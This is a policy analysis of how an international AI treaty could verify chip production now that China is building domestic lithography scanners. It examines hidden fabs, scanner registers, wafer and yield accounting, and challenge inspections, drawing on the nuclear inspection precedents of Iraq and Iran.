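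As written, the draft requires the Executive Council to agree to every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, including domestic sales. The United States could therefore veto a Shanghai toolmaker's deliveries to a Shanghai fab, and China could veto Lam's deliveries to Intel. Both governments might find this hard to accept. Without foreign records, the council would learn of a domestic delivery only if the seller, the buyer or an informant reported it.

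Domestic tools could make a treaty easier to agree on. A China that relies on ASML has reason to fear that Washington will use the treaty to keep it dependent, or will cut off its supplies during an unrelated dispute. With its own tools, China could accept limits on AI chips without putting its phone and car industries at risk. The strength of this argument depends on Beijing's motives, which outsiders can only guess at. Domestic tools also wouldn't help American officials check that China was complying.

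### A party that hides a production line

A state that wants secret AI chips has to obtain scanners, other machines, materials, memory and packaging. Today many of these purchases cross a border and leave a record with a foreign firm. With an all-domestic toolchain, the state could buy everything at home and leave no such record.

A state could also run the secret line without a secret building, by putting undeclared scanners in a declared 28 nm fab or by sending some wafers from a declared fab to a neighbouring one over a wafer bridge. This weakens Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that covert fabs are easier to find than data centres, because satellite images show the building but not what the machines inside are printing.

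Secret production would also prolong the search for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters monitoring, inspectors need to find hidden chips only when the agreement begins. In a post about cheating by member states, a member of MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. He expects the number to fall as chips break, though he knows of no good estimate of how long they last.

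A hidden fab would replace a state's hidden chips as they fail. Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100-equivalents when the treaty begins and a fifth of its hidden chips fail each year. The table adds the output of five undeclared Chinese scanners, running at the speeds and yields of the prototype and low cases in the compute estimate above.

| Secret production | New H100-equivalents a year | Hidden stock after ten years |
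| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 11,000 |
| Five scanners, prototype case | 2,400 | 21,000 |
| Five scanners, low case | 56,000 | 260,000 |

Five very slow scanners would leave roughly twice as much stock after ten years as no production would. Five scanners at the low case's speed would more than double the original stock. Both estimates assume the scanners can print 7 nm chips, which nobody has yet shown.

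A partly domestic toolchain hides a secret chip programme less well than a fully domestic one. China might have its own scanners that no foreign firm had counted but still need Japanese resist and American inspection machines. It could divert these from declared fabs, and a small line would need so little that the diversion could pass as ordinary waste. Supplier records are therefore better at revealing a large secret programme than a small one, even before China replaces the last foreign items.

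### A state that stays out or withdraws

A state outside the treaty has no duty to declare anything, so the members would rely on denying it chips and chipmaking machines. MIRI argues in a companion post that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips that outsiders already had would break or become obsolete.

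This plan could still work if China had its own toolmakers, provided that China joined and enforced the export rules, because the members would just have one more supplier to control. If China stayed out, the plan would fail to constrain China, which could keep replacing its chips, and possibly any country that bought its machines. China would also have less reason to join. MIRI proposes access to the coalition's computing clusters as an incentive and denial of chips and chipmaking equipment as a penalty, and both matter less to a state that can make its own.

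Scher and colleagues would restrict sales of chipmaking machines more tightly than sales of chips because a state might withdraw from the agreement. A chip is useful for only a few years, but the machines can produce chips for many more, so a state could join, build a chip industry and then quit. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that export controls can be made robust against a state that later decides to break the agreement.

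In the first months after China withdrew from a treaty, the chips it already had would matter more than toolmakers. Koopmanschap and Barten use an Epoch AI count that puts China's stock at 1.12 million frontier AI chips. If each matched an H100 and all of them ran at a third of peak speed on one training run, they could perform 10²⁷ operations, the highest training limit in any of the proposals, in about a month. The run would take longer in practice because many of the chips are weaker than an H100 and they are scattered across the country, but China would not need a new scanner.

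The draft tries to prevent this by requiring a state that leaves to help neutralise its AI chip clusters over 12 months. Toolmakers matter most if that works, because the state then has to rebuild its clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled both its AI chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but their draft leaves the fabs standing. A China with working fabs and domestic tools could probably rebuild in a few years, since Huawei already makes about 880,000 H100-equivalents a year with mostly imported tools.

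With a partly domestic toolchain, the other members could still stop supplying photoresist and parts if China withdrew from the treaty. Chinese fabs might continue for about a year on their stocks of resist, long enough to make many chips. But the other members would know that production was likely to fall, and could use the year to negotiate or impose other penalties. If the toolchain were entirely domestic, China would not face this deadline.

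### Whether Chinese toolmakers could be monitored instead

Monitors might be able to watch the new Chinese toolmakers. There are few of them, and one firm, Aishengna, reportedly leads production of immersion scanners. Monitors could watch one assembly plant more easily than every building where a scanner might end up. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which would strengthen controls on fabs as treaty limits fall. Scher and Thiergart propose a register of the main production facilities in the chip supply chain, which could include Chinese facilities.

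An all-domestic industry would even help verification in some ways. Monitors could compare the scanner maker's declared output with its purchases of lenses, lasers and stages, and with the deliveries fabs report. A false figure from one firm would conflict with the other records unless several firms lied consistently.

But one government could order all of them to do so. The state has reportedly already hidden one toolmaking project, the EUV work in Shenzhen. A treaty body that monitored every known toolmaker would still not know whether others existed. It would also have to establish how many domestic scanners China had built before monitoring began, using records that outsiders could not have checked at the time.

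A foreign toolmaker that falsified its records to help China cheat would risk prosecution at home, whereas a Chinese one might be punished for refusing to falsify them. Foreign suppliers are not perfectly neutral. ASML makes money from Chinese sales, and Beijing could suspect Dutch or American firms of passing commercial secrets to their governments. If outsiders could check the information on site, monitoring Chinese toolmakers could replace much of what foreign suppliers provide about declared machines, but not the suppliers' independence, which makes their records valuable when a state is hiding something.

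The best time to start a register of Chinese immersion scanners would be while there are few of them. If the reported plans are right, a register begun at the end of 2026 would have to cover about five new production machines and a few earlier test models, compared with 25 or more machines a year later.

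## Verifying chip production by inspection on a state's own territory

If foreign sales records no longer show how many chips a state can make, inspectors have to count the machines, wafers and chips inside the country. A regime that did not depend on foreign suppliers would have six parts.

| Part | What inspectors would do | Closest precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | Obtain a list of toolmakers, key component makers, fabs and existing scanners | Declarations of nuclear sites and workshops |
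| Registration | Record each new scanner as it leaves the factory | Gate monitoring at missile plants under a 1987 US–Soviet treaty |
| Monitoring | Watch fabs continuously with cameras, seals and counters | Cameras and seals at nuclear plants |
| Reconciliation | Compare wafers, masks and chips | Accounting for uranium and plutonium |
| Challenge inspections | Visit suspected sites at short notice | Chemical Weapons Convention |
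| Whistleblower protection | Let insiders report violations safely | Interviews with Iraqi weapons scientists |

### Declaring and registering scanners

Each state would first name the firms that assemble scanners and those that make the scarcest parts, such as projection lenses, lasers and stages. It would also list its fabs, mask shops and packaging plants, and every scanner it already had, including test machines. Inspectors could check imported scanners against ASML's and Nikon's sales records, but they would have to inspect Chinese-built ones in person.

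The treaty would have to define a fab by where wafers can travel. SemiAnalysis described two SMIC buildings connected by a wafer bridge, which SMIC could otherwise declare as separate fabs. A simple rule would treat buildings as one site if wafers can pass between them without going through a monitored gate.

The declaration should also cover every immersion and EUV scanner, whatever its buyer plans to make. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members need the Executive Council's consent to transfer equipment for making AI chips but can freely trade equipment for making other advanced chips. The same immersion scanner can be used for both, so a Chinese toolmaker could deliver one to a fab as phone-chip equipment without the Council's consent.

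Inspectors would check for new scanners at the gate of the assembly plant. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used this method for missiles. For thirteen years, American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant gate in Utah. They could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the plants.

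A scanner leaves its factory in many crates, and a state could ship the parts separately and assemble them elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore do best to attach the identity tag to the projection lens, which is the hardest part to replace and too big to fit in a briefcase. They would then confirm that the tagged machine had arrived at the declared fab, and watch whenever the fab moved or scrapped it.

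Inspectors can get a second count of scanners by monitoring the lens maker. Suppose it has delivered 30 lenses since the register began. If 25 are in registered scanners, three are in storage and inspectors saw one destroyed, then one is missing and may be in an unregistered scanner. In the three cases of the compute estimate above, one such scanner could make about 480, 11,000 or 230,000 H100-equivalents a year. If a treaty allowed clusters of up to 10,000 H100-equivalents, the scanner would take about two decades to make that many at the lowest rate and less than a year at the middle rate.

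### Counting wafers, masks and chips

Inside the fabs, sealed counters on the scanners would log how many wafers each one exposed and which masks it used. Cameras would cover the doors through which wafers enter and leave, and seals would show whether anyone had started an idle scanner. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, already collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and has installed more than 23,000 seals. By comparison, even the highest estimate of China's imported immersion fleet, plus the domestic machines planned by the end of 2027, comes to about 375 scanners.

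Inspectors would then check whether a fab's scanner logs match its declared production. Suppose a fab declares 10,000 wafers a month, each with 40 immersion exposures. Its scanners should log 400,000 exposures a month. If they log 430,000, the extra 30,000 may come from routine test wafers and from wafers that the fab routinely stripped and exposed again. They may also come from 750 undeclared wafers, which could hold 2,100 to 7,500 H100-equivalents at the yields used above. To tell which, inspectors would also need to count the test wafers and repeat exposures.

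Masks help inspectors tell what a fab is making because every chip design needs its own set of several dozen. A fab secretly printing AI chips would need an additional set of masks and would have to keep its use out of the scanner logs. Inspectors could compare the logs with the mask shops' records and look at the finished chips.

Scher and colleagues say that current AI chips are easy to recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The memory test is already out of date, because half of the Ascend chips that Huawei plans to make in 2026 use more ordinary memory. Inspectors would have to look for the circuits instead, by examining the processor or its masks.

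The easiest way for a fab to cheat is to under-report its yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose a fab starts 5,000 AI wafers a month with 143 dies on each, or 715,000 dies. If 35 percent of them work and the fab reports 25 percent, it can keep 71,500 good dies, enough for about 14,000 H100-equivalents a month. Outsiders do not know SMIC's yields, so a false figure might look plausible for years. Inspectors can prevent this by counting every die and watching the fab destroy the ones it reports as failures, so that it gains nothing by labelling good dies as bad. The remaining dies would go under guard to the packaging plant, where inspectors would match them with finished chips.

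All of these checks apply to declared sites. The counters would have to be hard to falsify, and neither the United States nor China would trust one built by the other country's firms. The two governments would probably have to design the counters together and pick samples at random to take apart.

### Finding what a state did not declare

A state might also put unregistered scanners into an old fab that has no continuous monitoring. Short-notice visits to randomly chosen fabs would make this risky. If a country had 100 such fabs and inspectors visited ten of them each month, the chance of reaching any particular one within a year would be

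1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72 percent

Random visits to declared fabs cannot find an undeclared one. For that, a treaty needs challenge inspections, which let one party demand access to a site it suspects. Inspectors could also use them to check whether a particle accelerator supplies light to lithography scanners in a cleanroom.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. Scher and colleagues model their draft on the convention, but its Article III has the Executive Council approve challenge inspections and requires consensus for the council's proactive decisions. The council's first members are the United States and China, so unless another article overrides this, either country could veto an inspection of its own site.

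Even the stronger chemical rule has never been invoked. Governments hesitate to reveal their intelligence, or to accuse another state and then find nothing. A scanner register could help, because routine checks against it could reveal discrepancies, such as a missing lens, that justify a visit without exposing a spy.

Insiders could also reveal hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews could check claims about chip production. Several people with knowledge of the Shenzhen EUV project spoke to Reuters despite the secrecy, which gives this idea some support. A working fab would need many more people than a prototype, and more of its suppliers would know about it.

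Those sources took a large risk, and a treaty would have to reduce it. Inspectors could routinely interview randomly chosen staff in private, so that nobody stood out by talking to them, and other treaty members could offer asylum to informants and their families. Domestic laws against retaliation would protect informants less, because the state enforcing those laws would be the same one trying to hide a violation.

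### What existing AI proposals cover

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to this regime. It calls for monitoring chip fabs and "key inputs to chip production", so that no unmonitored supply chain develops. Monitoring follows a chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared data centre, and covers memory as well as processors. If a fab closes or switches to other products, inspectors oversee the change.

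The article applies to plants that make AI chips or "relevant hardware", but it leaves the definition of that term and the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written. The article would cover a lithography scanner factory in Shanghai only if the annex included toolmakers.

Article VIII restricts research on advances in making AI-relevant chips, which could cover much of what Chinese scanner engineers do. Their machines would stay roughly where they were, several years behind ASML's, while existing ASML scanners kept working. Beijing would have good reason to see this as a way to make its dependence on ASML permanent. A treaty could instead allow the research and register the resulting machines, but China's chipmaking capacity would then keep growing.

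The other main proposals start from the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest taking a first inventory, either through declarations and inspections or by monitoring fabs, and then using cameras to check that the chips stay in place. They stress that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. This is encouraging for fab inspections, which need little new technology. In their summary, they treat the fab as a place to begin tracking chips and do not discuss who made its machines.

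The Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, assumes that states can train large models across many small data centres, so inspectors have to watch small sites as well as large ones. It concludes that nobody can verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could change this. The agreements it assesses include ones to share chips and to regulate how states use them, but it has no separate category for limits on how many chips a state makes.

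Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, one attaches taps to the network between them, and one attaches sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. According to the paper, each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built.

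This is harder to believe for chips from a secret Chinese line. The state could omit or falsify the security features, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for this layer. Inspectors can attach a tap or a sensor only to a chip they know about. Most of the verification would have to come from the three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of those layers unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

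*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends an agreement called Plan A, under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, says the two governments would track 98.5 percent of AI chips through audited sites called "whitesites". It also says the plan assumes it would take ten years before states could build computing capacity that others cannot track.

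Those ten years depend on how fast Chinese toolmakers progress. The organisation's lithography forecast puts large-scale Chinese 7 nm production on domestic scanners in the mid-2030s, which roughly fits an agreement that starts soon. But a state that accepted heavy losses could make AI chips on those scanners some years earlier. If 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million frontier AI chips escaped tracking, about 300,000 would be unaccounted for. In the low case above, 25 undeclared scanners would make almost that many H100-equivalents in a single year. Plan A therefore needs an accurate count of Chinese scanners well before the ten years end.

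### What inspectors learned in Iraq

The nuclear inspectors' worst failure was in Iraq, where they trusted the state's declarations. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most states to declare all the nuclear material on their territory, and international inspectors check that the declared material and equipment are not going into weapons, as Mauricio Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*. Iraq had joined the treaty and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s.

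After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Some of it was in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors had visited regularly before the war. On those earlier visits, they had checked that Iraq's declarations were correct, but had little power to check that they were complete.

One of Iraq's methods for enriching uranium used electromagnetic separators, a technology that the United States had developed during the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient. Export controls barely covered the technology because other countries considered it obsolete, and Iraqi workshops could make many of the parts. A state that cannot buy EUV scanners might likewise make AI chips with older immersion lithography and its own machines, at a cost that no commercial firm would accept.

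The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplementary agreement. States that accept it must describe every building on their nuclear sites. They must also declare workshops that make certain components, including the rotor tubes that spin inside uranium centrifuges, even if the workshops never handle uranium. Inspectors can usually demand access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They compare their findings with the state's reports and with outside information such as satellite images.

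A similar rule for chips would require states to declare the workshops that make lenses, lasers and wafer stages. It would not catch a state that declared nothing, but it would give inspectors grounds to ask questions if an undeclared lens workshop were discovered. Under the older nuclear rules, inspectors had little authority to ask about a workshop that held no nuclear material.

### How Iran's monitoring worked and ended

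The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and agreed to keep no more than about 6,100 installed. To check that Iran was not building others in secret, the IAEA received an inventory of all rotor tubes and of bellows, the flexible joints between tubes, and could count and number them. Iran also had to declare the machines that shaped these parts and let the agency monitor them continuously. This monitoring was supposed to last 20 years.

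For scanners, inspectors could similarly monitor the machines that polish and measure lenses. If they knew how many lenses those machines could produce, a state that built scanners in a second, hidden factory would also have to hide a separate lens workshop.

The monitoring in Iran worked for about five years. The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran had kept to its limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year and stopped the extra monitoring in February 2021. At first the cameras kept running, but Iran held on to the recordings. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras.

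The IAEA has since reported that it lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotor tubes and bellows. Without an unbroken record, inspectors could not know whether a later count was complete, even if they counted everything they were shown. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, outsiders could not say how many spare centrifuges Iran had elsewhere.

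A gap in a scanner register would have the same effect. If Chinese firms were building 20 machines a year and monitoring stopped for two years, returning inspectors would have to find up to 40 scanners they had never seen. In the low case, 40 scanners could make about 450,000 H100-equivalents a year.

### Where scanners differ from centrifuges

Scanners are easier to count than centrifuges. Iran could make thousands of small centrifuges in ordinary workshops, whereas Chinese firms plan 25 immersion scanners by the end of 2027. A scanner also needs a cleanroom, a coater, dozens of other machines and a large trained staff to produce anything.

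Each scanner matters much more than a centrifuge. Iran would have needed roughly 6,000 of its first-generation centrifuges running for a year to enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb, so losing track of a dozen made little difference. A dozen missing scanners could make enough chips for a serious secret AI programme. Even one slow prototype, if it could print working 7 nm chips, could soon make enough to exceed the draft agreement's limit on clusters.

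Uranium also leaves particles on surfaces. Inspectors can collect them with a cloth, sometimes years later, and learn what a plant enriched and to what level. A fab that secretly made AI chips would leave nothing comparable, because it uses much the same gases, metals and resists as one that makes phone processors. Inspectors would depend more heavily on finding the chips and on counters and cameras, which a state can switch off.

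The last difference is commercial. Few private firms would suffer if inspectors learned how Iran shaped its rotor tubes, but chip fabs belong to some of the world's most valuable companies, whose customers compete with one another.

### Objections to inspection

Chipmakers regard yield as one of their closest secrets, but inspectors need it more than any other figure. Inspectors could work with less information than a competitor would want. Wafer counts and mask numbers reveal little about how a fab etches a film, and inspectors who see dies going to destruction need not know why they failed. The Additional Protocol already lets states limit access to protect commercially sensitive information. Chinese inspectors at Intel and American inspectors at SMIC would still learn roughly how well each company's process worked.

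Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and treat it as the central political difficulty in some AI agreements. States have reason to fear that inspections will be used for spying. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, which damaged the inspectors' claim to neutrality. Using inspectors from third countries would make spying less likely, but the inspection teams would need engineers who understand fabs, and most of those work for the firms or countries under inspection.

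China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since let international inspectors visit its chemical plants. China and the United States have also both accepted versions of the Additional Protocol, but as recognised nuclear powers they accepted much weaker obligations than other states, and the American version excludes anything the United States considers a matter of national security. Both countries would probably ask for similar exemptions for fabs that make military chips. If every exempt fab could hold immersion scanners, the exemptions would defeat the purpose of the register. A more workable compromise would let inspectors count the scanners and wafers at these fabs without seeing the chip designs.

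Other critics worry about domestic surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that several people called Plan A's chip tracking Orwellian, and rejects the charge. The charge is even weaker against production monitoring, which affects toolmakers, component makers, mask shops, fabs and packaging plants, but not people who merely own a computer.

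American, Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms would have to accept the same rules as Chinese firms. Most of the burden would fall on the non-Chinese firms, since ASML alone makes far more scanners than China's toolmakers do.

Taiwan is the hardest case, because TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. The precedent shows that the legal problem is solvable, but Beijing would have much more influence over the new body than it has over the IAEA, because it would hold a veto on the Executive Council and help to choose the head of the organisation that inspected TSMC. Taipei might well refuse, and China is unlikely to open SMIC's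 fabs if TSMC's stay closed.

### Whether monitoring can keep a state in an agreement

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the writer Dave Friedman argues that Plan A's designers have confused a shared fear with a bargain both sides would want to keep. Monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but it cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders, technology and relative power change. He notes that the plan's own analysis puts the odds of collapse or serious damage within a decade at roughly 48 percent.

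Friedman also disputes supporters' claim that such a system could be "trustless". The parties would still have to trust each other's first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. The first declaration matters for scanners because no later check can make up for machines that China left off it. He says the project's own assessment found that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring had not started or was behind schedule, although the scenario reaches worldwide enforcement in about three years.

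Iran's case supports his main argument, because the monitoring there was working when the United States left the deal, and better cameras would not have kept Washington in it. But the monitoring was still useful after the agreement failed. Everyone knew when the cameras came down, and the IAEA's last good inventory remained the starting point for every later estimate.

The last inventory of scanners would stay useful for longer, at least as a national total. If China had 375 immersion scanners when it withdrew and built 20 more a year, the old count would be about 5 percent too low after one year and 10 percent after two. Other governments could use it to estimate how quickly China might rebuild its AI clusters and decide how to respond. The count would be less useful for locating the machines, and it would quickly become outdated if China sharply increased production. An even chance of collapse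 therefore strengthens the case for starting the register early, even though it weakens the case for relying on an agreement.

Friedman is open to cooperation. He describes advanced chip production as easier to observe than ordinary software development, and would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse. A register of new immersion scanners, with no limit on their number, would be a very narrow obligation. It would be easier to accept than Plan A's limits because neither side would give up any capacity, but it would not slow AI development.

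### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced concerns chip production. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. The Chinese account, she reported, said that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree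 on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of this commitment in any written statement from the talks.

In the talks, the two sides agreed to keep a communication channel open but did not decide whether to limit training runs or chips, declare any facilities or admit inspectors. Each of the reported commitments is also hard to check from outside.

The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use the new dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, call for the two countries to develop verification tools that both would trust. They divide the options into oversight, mathematical or technical proof, and monitoring built into infrastructure, and say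 that these differ in maturity. Fab inspections are mainly a form of oversight, which is one reason they could start sooner.

American policy on chipmaking tools is also unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. If Washington bargains, it could offer to relax some controls in return for a scanner register, though it will have less to offer if Congress passes the MATCH Act.

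A register would also need the participation of governments outside the US–China dialogue, such as the Netherlands, because China would expect ASML's factory there to declare its machines too.
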